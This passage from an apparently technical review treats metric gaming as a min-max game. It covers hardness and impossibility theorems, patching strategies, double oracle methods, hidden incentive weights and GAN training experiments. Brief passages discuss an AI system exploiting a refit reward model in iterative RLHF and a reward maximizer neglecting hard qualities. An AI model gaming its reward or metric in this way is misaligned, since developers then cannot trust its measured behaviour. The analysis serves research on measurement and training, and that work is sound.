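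These results concern algorithms that can read the full formula for the payoff, and they depend on an unproved assumption. Other limits need no such assumption because they count *queries*, the points at which an algorithm requests the payoff and its slopes. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that the number of queries is, in the worst case, exponential in 1/ε or in the number of variables. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) proved both kinds of result in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* for players who each control one number.

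| Players' variables | What the algorithm can see | Limit in the worst case | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Payoff and slopes where it asks | Queries exponential in 1/ε or the number of variables | None |
| One each | Payoff and slopes where it asks | At least about 1/√ε queries, if it does not randomize | None |
| Many | The full formula | No polynomial-time algorithm | PPAD is not in P |
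| One each | The full formula | No algorithm polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy | CLS is not in P |

P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and CLS is a part of PPAD in which a score also rises along every path. The limit in the second row means that increasing accuracy a hundredfold requires at least about ten times as many queries. That is manageable, but if the number of queries grew exponentially with the number of variables, any training run with many variables would be infeasible.

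The two assumptions remain open in late 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm takes time of about 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n) for n variables. The algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, so it does not put PPAD in P, and the min-max results never used the exponential-time hypothesis.

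The evidence that PPAD is hard comes largely from cryptography. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, derive this hardness from the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors and a widely believed complexity assumption. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2026 derivation from the hardness of another lattice problem, short integer solution. None of these assumptions has been proved.

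### What the general impossibility theorems rule out

Other theorems concern players whose interests are not directly opposed. A learning rule is *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a unique equilibrium are considered.

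The theorem rules out a single rule that converges in every game. Any given rule fails in some game, but another rule may converge there. The proof also covers only smooth, deterministic adjustment from the current strategies, without memory. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, found that random experimentation combined with some memory can succeed. If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach one.

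*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), by Milionis and others, presents particular games in which no continuous rule for updating mixed strategies leads to an equilibrium from every starting point, even if the rule uses everything about everyone's payoffs. For some games, the same is true of approximate equilibria. A rule could still converge from other starting points, perhaps most of them, and the theorem does not cover rules that search at random.

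Both theorems are consistent with the convergence of extragradient in finite zero-sum games. In these games, a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own, and extragradient converges to an equilibrium from every starting point, so they are not among the games in which every rule fails. The theorems matter for metrics when the optimizer's goals are not the opposite of the designer's, as with a hospital manager who cares about both the rating and the patients.

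*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) tries to connect these theorems with computational hardness. It conjectures that if every game had a convergent rule whose individual steps were easy to compute, PPAD would be in P, and it proves a version with a weaker conclusion.

### Whether trained networks avoid the worst cases

Most of these results come from games built to be difficult, which may never arise in an ordinary training run. This objection is strongest against the hardness theorems, because their payoffs encode a maze of paths, and one unsolvable maze is little evidence about a typical pair of networks. Real problems may also satisfy favorable conditions. Jin and colleagues show that the designer's best commitment is a local minimax point if all the optimizer's local best replies to a measure are equally good globally and the payoff curves downward near each of them.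 They note that several machine-learning problems have this property. Hsieh and colleagues prove that play that starts near a critical point converges to it with high probability if the continuous motion pulls inward there.

The reply is weaker against attracting cycles. Hsieh and colleagues' example needs only two variables and an arbitrarily small change to xy, and its cycle survives further small changes, whereas such changes can destroy the neutral circles of the plain xy game. If the added term had been −εy²/2, play would have spiraled in to the center instead. Small curvatures therefore determine whether play converges or settles into a lasting cycle, and a designer has no general reason to expect the sign that produces convergence.

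Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such cycles occur in large GANs, and they did not claim that cycles are the main cause of failed training. Measuring rotation in trained networks gives more direct evidence of whether they occur than constructing more example games. These measurements cannot show whether a metric is safe once training has settled, because the optimizer may have stopped searching, as in the game where the apparent damage was 0.39 but 1.65 was possible. To test that, the designer has to look for exploits far from the current one.

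## Which cases of metric revision meet the assumptions of the theorems

The theorems start from a payoff, but in a real contest over a measure we first have to work out what each side wants. Let x now stand for the optimizer's behavior, and let V(x) be its true value to the designer. The designer chooses w, which might be a list of weights, and w determines the score M_w(x) that each behavior receives. The optimizer chooses x to maximize

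M_w(x) − c(x),

where c(x) is the cost of the behavior in effort, money or risk. In these terms, an exploit has a high M_w(x) but a low V(x). The kind of game that results depends on how the designer chooses w.

### When the contest is zero-sum

Suppose the designer has examples of good behavior, such as real photographs or essays by strong students, and chooses w so that these score well and the optimizer's behavior scores badly. If M_w(r) is the average score of the reference examples, the designer wants M_w(x) − M_w(r) to be small. Both aims fit into one payoff:

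f(w, x) = M_w(x) − M_w(r) − c(x).

The designer's choice of w does not affect c(x), and the optimizer's choice of x does not affect M_w(r). The designer therefore does best by minimizing f and the optimizer by maximizing it, so the contest can be treated as zero-sum here. The discriminator in a GAN is trained in roughly this way. But the payoff does not include V(x), so at equilibrium the optimizer's behavior resembles the reference examples only in the respects that the available measures can detect.

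The game is different when the designer fits the metric to the true value. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies an AI system that trains against a reward model while developers repeatedly refit the reward model to the system's latest outputs. In the simplest version, the reward model minimizes its squared error against the true value, and the AI system maximizes the reward model's score. This game isn't zero-sum, because an accurate high score serves both objectives.

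The cycle can disappear if the designer wants correct scores rather than low ones. Suppose that M_w(x) = wx, that no behavior has any real value, and that the optimizer has no costs. If the designer wants low scores, this is the xy game, and play circles in continuous time. If the designer instead minimizes the squared error ½(wx)², w falls at the rate wx² while the optimizer raises x at the rate w. From w = 1 and x = 0, play follows the curve w = 1 − x³/3 and comes to rest at w = 0 and x ≈ 1.44. A designer who wants low scores would continue past w = 0, because a negative weight lowers the score further, but one who wants correct scores has no reason to. Convergence is harder with real reward models, partly because the AI system's outputs affect what the next reward model learns.

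The contest also stops being zero-sum if the optimizer's score doesn't depend on how much damage it does. In the two-check game, suppose either exploit raises the optimizer's score by 1 when it gets through, but exploit a still does 3 in damage to the designer and exploit b does 1. The two exploits now have the same expected score when the designer runs the checks equally often, so at equilibrium the designer runs check A half the time instead of three quarters. The optimizer still uses exploit a one time in four, and the expected damage is still 0.75.

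Play under the replicator equation still cycles. The rate of change of q becomes q(1 − q)(1 − 2p), and play follows closed curves around the new equilibrium, with an average damage of 0.75. But the designer can now do better by announcing that check A will run 51 percent of the time and sticking to that, instead of learning. Exploit b then gets through slightly more often than exploit a, so the optimizer chooses b, and the damage is 0.51 per round. In the zero-sum version, no announced odds could have brought the damage below 0.75. The designer can steer the optimizer toward the milder exploit here because the optimizer's payoff doesn't depend on how much damage an exploit does.

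Losing the zero-sum property can do more harm in larger games, as in Shapley's example, where even the averages fail to converge. It is also not always obvious which contests are zero-sum. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue against modeling adversarial training as zero-sum, even though it looks like a clear case because the classifier learns from inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it.

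The theorems about cycling also assume a fixed list of options, many rounds, players who move in small steps at similar speeds, and a designer who can revise freely. This table roughly classifies some typical contests.

| Contest | Designer's aim | Number of revisions | Faster side | Usual size of a revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator and image generator | Separate real from generated | Thousands | Neither by much | Small |
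| Spam filter and spammers | Separate spam from real mail | Hundreds | Often the filter | Small or medium |
| Reward model and AI system | Fit human judgments | A few | AI system | Large |
| School exam and schools | Measure what pupils know | Tens | Schools | Medium |
| Hospital targets and managers | Improve care | A few | Managers | Large |

Only the image generator comes close to meeting all these assumptions, but its payoff is generally not convex-concave. For the other contests, we have to ask how the prediction changes when an assumption fails.

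### Speed and the order of play

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a choice and a follower gives its best response. Models of gaming usually make the designer the leader, because the designer announces the rule. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on how fast each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails most likely to get past it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because their success depends on how the filter reacts. Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to create an apparent shortage, then returned once the platform's algorithm had raised prices.

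When the two sides update at sufficiently different speeds, simple learning rules provably converge to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. A designer with enough data and computing power can therefore determine which side leads by choosing how often to update. The proof assumes, among other things, that each side always has a unique best response.

Letting the optimizer lead may even be best. Zrnic and colleagues show that both sides prefer this in a standard prediction model (logistic regression) where people can change their recorded features but not the true outcome. People probably waste less effort on gaming when they know the designer will soon correct for it. In a zero-sum game, changing the order could never benefit both sides.

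However, a difference in speed does not always stop the cycling. Let the payoff be wx, with x between −1 and 1, and let the optimizer adjust K times as fast as the designer in continuous time. From w = 1, play ends up on a closed curve along which x swings between −1 and 1 while w swings between −1/√K and 1/√K. With K = 100, the measure w stays within 0.1 of its equilibrium value while the behavior x keeps moving back and forth over its whole range, so someone who watched only the measure would think the contest had nearly settled.

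*Two-timescale* gradient descent-ascent builds this difference into the step sizes. Let Φ(w) be the designer's worst-case loss, the largest value of f(w, x) over all x. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) proves that if the designer moves slowly enough, play will visit a point where Φ is nearly flat. This holds even if the payoff is not convex in w, as long as it is smooth and is concave in x, and x is bounded. The guarantee is for some round, not necessarily the last, and covers only the designer's choice, so x may keep swinging, as it does in the example.

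The designer must take smaller steps when the *condition number* κ is large, which happens when the payoff curves only weakly around the optimizer's best response. In the theorem, the designer's step is 16(κ + 1)² times smaller than the optimizer's, or 1,936 times smaller for κ = 10. Lin and colleagues cite later work showing that a ratio proportional to κ is enough near a solution. With no curvature, as in wx, the designer's step has to shrink as the fourth power of the permitted error, and reducing the error tenfold can take a million times as many slope evaluations.

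Schools with a full year to adapt to an exam may come close to a best response before the next revision. But an exam board can't make thousands of tiny changes, so it can apply the idea behind the theorem more easily than the theorem itself.

### Small steps and complete patches

A designer who waits until the optimizer has fully adapted faces the worst exploit against the current measure. If that exploit is unique, then by *Danskin's theorem* the slope of the worst-case loss Φ in w equals the slope of the damage from that exploit alone, with x held fixed. The designer can ignore the optimizer's reaction to a very small revision because the exploit is already at a maximum, so adjusting it slightly adds almost nothing to the damage. A small enough step against that exploit therefore lowers the worst-case loss.

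A complete patch has no such guarantee. Take the payoff wx again, with both w and x between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |w|, so the best measure is w = 0. If w is 1, the optimizer chooses x = 1. A designer who patches that exploit as fully as possible moves to w = −1, the optimizer switches to x = −1, and the designer goes back to w = 1. This cycle repeats forever, and the worst-case loss stays at 1.

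If the designer moves only a fraction α of the way to the complete patch, the measure moves from w = 1 toward 0, overshoots slightly, and ends up alternating between α/(2 − α) and −α/(2 − α).

| Share of the complete patch | Rounds until w first reaches or passes 0 | Worst-case loss in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 0.053 |
| 1 percent | 69 | 0.005 |

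For a designer with only ten revisions, moving about a tenth of the way each time works well here. This step size also works well in the two-check game if the designer announces the odds of each check but hides which one is drawn. After each round, the designer moves the odds a tenth of the way toward always running the check that stops the latest exploit. Once the probability of check A reaches the range between 67.5 and 77.5 percent, it stays there, and the damage averages about 0.83 per round, compared with 2 for complete patching in full view of the optimizer.

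A small step can raise the worst-case loss when several exploits are equally damaging. Such ties are likely to be common, because a designer who keeps reducing the damage from the worst exploit will bring it level with the next worst. Suppose a measure has two settings, u and v, both now at 0. Exploit 1 does damage u + 2v and exploit 2 does damage u − 2v, so the two are tied. A step of size h down the slope for exploit 1 lowers u by h and v by 2h. The damage from exploit 1 falls by 5h, but the damage from exploit 2 rises by 3h, and so does the worst-case loss. Lowering u alone by h would have reduced the damage from both.

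*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this mistake in the theory of adversarial training. It used Danskin's theorem to argue that a step against any one worst attack lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the slope is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gave a counterexample in which the loss may rise however small the step. It also proposed a method that, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), searches for the best weighted combination of the slopes for several attacks. In the example with u and v, equal weights give the step that lowers u alone.

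The theorem allows for ties. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version for damage that is convex in w, in which the possible slopes of Φ at a tie are all the weighted averages of the tied exploits' slopes. With the payoff wx, every x ties at w = 0, so the possible slopes run from −1 to 1. Because this range includes 0, w = 0 is the best measure. With the same convexity, small enough steps against a single worst exploit still bring the designer closer to the best measure, even though the worst-case loss rises in some rounds.

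A more practical difficulty is finding the true worst exploit, which the designer needs. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an inferior solution can give a slope of zero. The designer would then stop revising while a worse exploit remained.

### Few rounds and costly revisions

Ten revisions are too few to reveal a slow cycle. In the xy game with alternating steps of 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 rounds, so ten rounds cover less than a sixth of it. If play starts at x = 1 and y = 0, each player moves in only one direction during those rounds, so nobody could tell from them whether the contest was cycling or drifting. Larger revisions reveal the cycle sooner. With alternating steps of 1, play returns to its starting point after 6 rounds.

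The theorems also assume that the designer can change the measure at no cost. In practice, a change may require retraining inspectors and can make results hard to compare with those of earlier years. Suppose a patching designer in the two-check game pays 2 units to change the check, and does so only if repeating the last exploit once would do more damage than that. The designer will switch from B to A, because exploit a does 3 units of damage, but not from A to B, because exploit b does only 1. Play stops at check A and exploit b, with damage of 1 per round instead of the average of 2 under free patching. A cost of revision can therefore end a cycle and leave the designer better off. But if a change cost 4 units, a designer who started with check B would keep it and suffer 3 units of damage every round.

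### Lists of exploits that grow

In practice neither side begins with a full list of options. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) presents the *double oracle* method, which shows what a designer can achieve by keeping every option that turns up. Each round has three steps.

1. Find the equilibrium of the game that contains only the checks and exploits on the list so far.
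2. For each side, find the best response to the other's equilibrium mix, choosing from all possible options.
3. Add these responses to the list, and stop if both were already on it.

Suppose the two-check game starts with only check A and exploit a on the list. The optimizer's best response to A is exploit b, which is added to the list. With check A and both exploits available, the optimizer uses b, and the designer's best response is check B, which is also added. The third round produces the equilibrium mix of 75 percent A and 25 percent B, and the method stops because no new option improves on it. A patching designer finds the same two checks but drops one whenever it adopts the other.

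McMahan and colleagues prove that the method reaches an equilibrium in every finite game. Every round except the last adds at least one option, so the list must eventually stop growing. When it does, neither side has a better response in the full game. Each round also gives bounds on the value of the full game. The lower bound is the least damage the designer can achieve against the optimizer's current mix, and the upper bound is the most damage the optimizer can cause against the designer's current mix. The players can stop early when these bounds are close.

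The method can finish long before it has listed every option. McMahan and colleagues tested it on seven versions of a problem in which a robot had to cross a room past hidden sensors, and it took between 14 and 47 rounds. The version that took 47 rounds had 328 possible sensor placements. Each round adds at most one placement, so the method used at most 48 of them.

But a finite number of rounds can still be very large. A measure with 30 yes-or-no settings has about a billion versions, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially. Finding a best response may also be very hard.

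If there are infinitely many possible exploits, the process may never end. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) shows that the process still reaches an approximate equilibrium in finitely many rounds when the options form a bounded continuous range and payoffs vary smoothly enough. Intuitively, an endless series of exploits in a bounded range must eventually include some that are almost the same as earlier ones, and the old checks handle these almost as well. Endless drift therefore requires exploits that keep differing substantially from all earlier ones.

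Suppose the optimizer has an unlimited supply of new exploits and the designer can run all its checks together. Each round, the optimizer finds an exploit that gets past every existing check, and the designer adds a check that stops it. No exploit returns, so this is drift, not a cycle. If every exploit does 1 unit of damage, the damage per round never falls. But if the first does 1 unit and each later one does half as much as the one before, the total damage over all rounds is 2 units. The harm from drift depends on whether later exploits are milder or rarer than early ones, which the theorems about cycles don't cover.

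Keeping old checks helps less if only one can run at a time. If n exploits each do 1 unit of damage and each needs its own check, then even the best strategy for choosing a check at random, with the choice hidden from the optimizer, lets through 1 − 1/n units per round on average. This is 0.5 units with two exploits and 0.9 with ten. A designer who faces a growing list of exploits would do better to look for checks that can run together than to add more checks to choose from.

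### Deliberately opaque incentives

Economists have studied hidden weights in games that are not zero-sum. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they did not know which parts the test would cover. They also describe how law schools gamed a published ranking formula, for example by cutting full-time enrollment to raise median test scores or creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

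In the model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. Each unit of effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome. If the employer openly pays the same rate for both, the worker does only the easier task. The paper proves that letting workers choose from a menu of simple linear contracts with different rates cannot get both types of worker to do both tasks. If a contract pays extra for a task to attract workers who find it hard, it attracts workers who find it easy even more.

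The opaque alternative is to toss a coin to decide which task earns the higher rate, and to keep the result from the worker until the work is done. In the simplest case, the employer pays a rate β for one task and nothing for the other. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both as insurance. Effort on the harder task pays off when the coin goes against the worker's preferred task, which is when the worker is poorer and extra money is worth more. At the worker's best choice, the gap between effort on the two tasks is

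ln λ / (rβ),

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a worker with r = 4 puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With r = 1, the figures are 0.31 and 0.12. Below about r = 0.4, the worker ignores the harder task, just as under the open contract.

The employer has to pay for this balance by compensating the worker for the added risk. Part of the risk comes from the coin toss, and the rest comes from errors in measuring performance, which partly cancel when pay depends on both tasks. In the example with λ = 1.2, if the errors are independent, the compensation for measurement error is about 2.4 times what it would be under an open contract that pays equally for both tasks and produces the same total effort (weighted by cost).

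Ederer and colleagues prove that opacity is worth this drawback only if three conditions hold. The worker must know something about the tasks that the employer doesn't, the worker must dislike risk enough to balance the two tasks, and the employer must value balance more strongly than the worker prefers the easier task. If any one fails, some open contract is better. When all three hold, opacity does best if the worker's preference between the tasks is weak, if the worker strongly dislikes risk and performance is measured accurately, or if the measurement errors for the two tasks nearly coincide. In the limit, the employer does as well as if it knew which task the worker found easier. These comparisons cover only linear pay rules, and a sufficiently complicated open contract could do better.

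The result is the same if the employer doesn't commit to the coin toss in advance but chooses the odds at the same time as the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. Ederer and colleagues found that the employer does at least as well by choosing between the two pay rules after seeing the results, because the worker then expects a neglected task to count for more. Manheim likewise suggests choosing some of the weights afterwards, but warns that this delays feedback and can look unfair or invite corruption.

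The need for risk aversion limits how well this model applies to AI training. A system that learns to maximize its average reward behaves like a worker with r = 0. It would treat a randomly chosen scoring rubric as the average of the possible rubrics and neglect the harder quality whenever doing so was worthwhile under that average. A hidden draw can still help against such a system, as it does in the two-check game, but only if the odds are set so that no exploit does well on average.

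## Experiments on generative adversarial networks

At every step in the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator adjusts its parameters to score real examples higher and generated ones lower. The generator, which turns random numbers into images or other data, adjusts its parameters to raise the scores of its outputs. The discriminator is therefore a changing metric, and the generator is the optimizer. An exploit is an output that scores well without resembling the real data.

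A GAN can go through thousands of revisions in a single training run, so researchers can watch a kind of contest that would take an exam board centuries. Most of the experiments below date from 2016 to 2020, when GANs were among the leading ways to generate images but often failed to train.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to one parameter per player. In their *Dirac-GAN*, every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number x, and the discriminator gives any number z the score wz. With the original GAN loss, and leaving out a constant, the payoff is

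f(w, x) = ln(1 + e^(wx)),

which the discriminator minimizes and the generator maximizes. The equilibrium is w = 0 and x = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives everything the same score.

In continuous time, w changes at the rate −xs and x at the rate ws, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The squared distance from equilibrium then changes at the rate

2w(−xs) + 2x(ws) = 0.

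Play therefore goes in circles, as in the xy game. Suppose the generator starts at x = 1 and the discriminator at w = 0. The discriminator learns to give lower scores to larger numbers, which pushes the generator down toward 0. But w is most negative when x reaches 0, so the generator moves past the data to the other side. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens in the opposite direction.

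With discrete steps, as in the xy game, simultaneous updates spiral outward and alternating updates stay on a cycle. Giving the discriminator several updates for each generator update doesn't help, and neither did different learning rates in Mescheder and colleagues' tests. The theorems showing that a fast follower helps assume that the follower has a best response. Here the discriminator has none unless x is exactly 0, because a steeper slope always separates the two points better.

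Once the generator has matched the data, nothing flattens the discriminator. If x is 0 and w is not, the discriminator's gradient is zero, so w does not change, while the generator still gains by moving away. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same problem affects images, because real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and the real data do not constrain how the discriminator's scores change in directions that lead out of that part.

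One remedy is a *gradient penalty*, which penalizes the discriminator for steep changes in score around real examples. In the Dirac-GAN, it adds (γ/2)w² to the discriminator's loss. The squared distance from equilibrium then changes at the rate −2γw², so it shrinks whenever the discriminator's slope w is nonzero. The penalty applies only to the discriminator, but the generator converges too, because the rotation keeps turning the generator's error into a slope that the penalty reduces.

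This table follows play that starts close to the equilibrium, with w = 0.

| Penalty γ | Motion | Distance left after 20 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circle | 100 percent |
| 0.2 | Inward spiral | 15 percent |
| 1 | Direct approach | 0.07 percent |
| 5 | Direct but slow approach | 37 percent |

The rotation disappears at γ = 1. A much larger penalty slows convergence, because the discriminator stays so flat that the generator receives only small gradients.

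For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with the penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the steps are small. They assumed that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from the data. In their tests on photographs from 1,000 categories and on large images of faces, training without a penalty soon collapsed to a narrow range of images, and adding the penalty made training stable.

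### Generators that hop between clusters

A richer test uses data with several clusters, or *modes*, so that a generator can match part of the data and neglect the rest. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) placed eight clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, evenly around a circle of radius 2. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units, and training alternated between updates to the two networks.

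The generator never covered the whole circle. It put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the circle from one to another. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes a similar result, in which a simple generator trained on six clusters oscillated among them and recovered only one at a time.

Metz and colleagues explain this in much the same way as one would explain patching in the two-check game. The generator does best against a fixed discriminator by putting all its output on the point with the highest score. The discriminator then lowers that point's score, and the generator moves to another. Since there are only a few clusters, the generator must return to old ones, so it cycles rather than drifting to new exploits.

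Their solution, *unrolling*, calculates each generator update by taking the discriminator's next few updates into account. With ten steps of look-ahead, the generator quickly spread its samples over all eight clusters and kept them there. Concentrating samples on one point no longer helps the generator when its update accounts for the discriminator learning to score that point lower.

Another experiment used images built from three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With the smallest discriminator, the generator produced about 31 of the combinations without unrolling and 327 with ten steps of unrolling. With a discriminator twice as large, it produced 628 and 817. Models of ordinary size covered all 1,000 without unrolling, so the severity of the problem depends a good deal on how capable the metric, here the discriminator, is. Unrolling is also an awkward remedy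 for someone who sets metrics, because the optimizer has to do the looking ahead.

### Optimistic updates in practice

Daskalakis and colleagues tested whether optimistic steps, which use the opponent's last change to predict its next one, would stop the cycling. They used *Wasserstein GANs*, in which the score can be any number but must not change too steeply between inputs.

In the simplest test, the generator had to learn the center of a cloud of points, at (3, 4). With a linear discriminator, this is a two-dimensional version of the xy game. Plain gradient steps, with the discriminator's parameters limited to a range, circled the right answer at every step size tested. Optimistic steps converged to it. Momentum, extra discriminator updates and a gradient penalty all narrowed the cycle without ending it. This gradient penalty pulls the discriminator's slope toward 1, instead of toward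 0 as in the Dirac-GAN result, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The next test used DNA sequences six letters long. Daskalakis and colleagues drew 40,000 of them from a known distribution, so they could measure exactly how far each generator was from that distribution. They trained 50 models for every combination of update rule and learning rate. When they selected models by the discriminator's loss on held-out data, the optimistic rule came closest to the true distribution. When they used the models from the end of training, an optimistic version of Adam did best.

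Optimistic training worked better with one discriminator update per generator update than with five. This makes sense because a discriminator that updates five times between generator updates is harder to predict. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, optimistic Adam outperformed ordinary Adam over 35 runs on the Inception score, which is higher when images are recognizable and varied.

Optimistic Adam did worse than ordinary Adam in a later comparison. In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) trained GANs on 16 clusters arranged in a grid. The average distance between generated and real data was 0.049 with optimistic Adam and 0.042 with ordinary Adam. So optimism's advantage in the xy game does not carry over reliably, even to small networks.

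### Rotation in larger networks

Cycles in toy examples don't establish whether larger GANs rotate too. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, devised a measurement called the *path-angle*. They drew a straight line through parameter space from the untrained networks to the trained ones. At each point on the line, they computed the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction of the two players' combined gradients.

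If play is only attracted to the trained networks, the cosine changes sign where the line passes them. If play only circles them, the cosine is near zero along most of the line, with a bump close to the trained networks, where the line cuts across the small circles around the true resting point. A mixture of attraction and rotation produces both a sign change and a bump.

Berard and colleagues examined two kinds of GAN on three data sets: a pair of one-dimensional clusters, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The bump appeared in every case. On the digits and CIFAR-10, it came with a change of sign, which suggests an inward spiral. The eigenvalues near the trained networks had large imaginary parts, which also suggests rotation, and in most cases their real parts indicated that the point was stable.

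This partly answers the question that Hsieh and colleagues left open. Real GANs do rotate, but in these measurements they rotated around points that also attract play, not in a lasting cycle. The measurements cover the slopes around networks that had already trained successfully, mostly with an extragradient version of Adam, so training that failed might look quite different.

The resting points were also not equilibria, because the generator could have improved its score by moving in certain directions if the discriminator had stayed fixed. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which would roll off if the saddle were still but can stay near the middle if the saddle turns fast enough. Similarly, the discriminator's response blocks each direction of escape soon after the generator starts to take it.

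### Freezing the discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, tested whether GAN training reaches an equilibrium. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 updates. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six experiments the objective improved rapidly, and the images lost all their quality.

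This is a particularly clean example of Goodhart's law. A discriminator that had guided the generator to good images became a bad measure as soon as it stopped changing. Its flaws had been there all along, and only its constant updates had kept the generator from exploiting them.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also prove that some GANs have no equilibrium. In one of their examples, the real data follow a bell curve around 0 that is wider than any curve the generator can produce. If the real data have a standard deviation of 2 and the generator's output can have at most 1, the generator comes closest by centering its curve on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator of limited steepness then scores each number by its distance from 0, because distant numbers are more common in the real data. Real examples get an average score of 1.60 and generated ones 0.80.

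But the generator can now raise its average score by shifting its output to one side. If it centers its output on 3 instead of 0, the average score rises to 3.00, nearly twice that of the real data. The discriminator would have to change in response, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. This problem doesn't occur if the generator's curve is too wide instead of too narrow, because the discriminator then gives higher scores to outputs closer to 0, and shifting the output would not raise the generator's score.

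Equilibria do exist when the generator can reproduce the data exactly. The convergence proof for the gradient penalty also assumes this, but practical generators usually can't do it. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore propose a weaker condition, in which the generator can't gain from any change once the discriminator has made a limited response. When they repeated the experiments with such a response, the images kept their quality. Similarly, a designer may have to judge a measure together with its later revisions, since the measure could fail badly if nobody maintained it.

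### Averaging weights and replaying old samples

If a generator circles a good solution, the average of its recent parameters might be closer to that solution than the latest ones are. Yazıcı and colleagues kept such an average alongside ordinary training, without feeding it back into the game. After each step they updated it by

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest parameters.

An exponential moving average with β = 0.9999 covers roughly the last 10,000 steps. In the xy game, this kind of average follows a smaller circle instead of converging. When β is 0.999 per unit of time, the circle's radius is about a thousandth of the original.

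The next table shows Fréchet Inception distances for one architecture with the original GAN loss. This distance compares statistics of the generated and real images, and lower values are better.

| Data set | Latest generator | Average that favors recent steps | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| STL-10 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet | 24.6 | 21.8 | 26.8 |

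The average that favors recent steps gave better images on all three data sets. The equal-weight average, which the averaging theorem would suggest, did worse than no averaging on two of them. On CIFAR-10, it gradually lost quality as it covered a longer period. Yazıcı and colleagues think the generator's parameters move to different regions during training, so a long average mixes incompatible networks. If the generator had been circling a fixed point, a longer average should have been better.

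So the parameters of these networks seem to have drifted as well as cycled. The networks' behavior may have drifted less, because many parameter settings can produce the same images. In the test with 16 clusters, the generator without averaging repeatedly dropped some clusters and later covered them again while dropping others, which is closer to a true cycle. The gains from averaging are weaker evidence of cycling, because engineers have long averaged the parameters of networks that train without an opponent.

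Another approach is to keep training the discriminator on old exploits. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes a GAN whose generator makes computer-drawn images look more realistic. The discriminator normally trains on only the latest generated images, so it can stop detecting older flaws, and the generator may then reintroduce them. To prevent this, the method takes half of the generated images in each training batch from a store of earlier ones. After every round, new images replace a random part of the store. If the store holds 100 batches of images, each image stays in it for 200 rounds on average.

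Keeping old discriminators seems less useful than keeping old images. Metz and colleagues trained the generator in the eight-cluster test against groups of past discriminators, and this did not visibly improve stability. Training became less stable with five discriminators saved at longer intervals. They suggest that an old discriminator is accurate only near the images it trained on and can no longer correct its weaknesses elsewhere. The generator would then exploit those weaknesses, and the newer discriminators would overcorrect in response.

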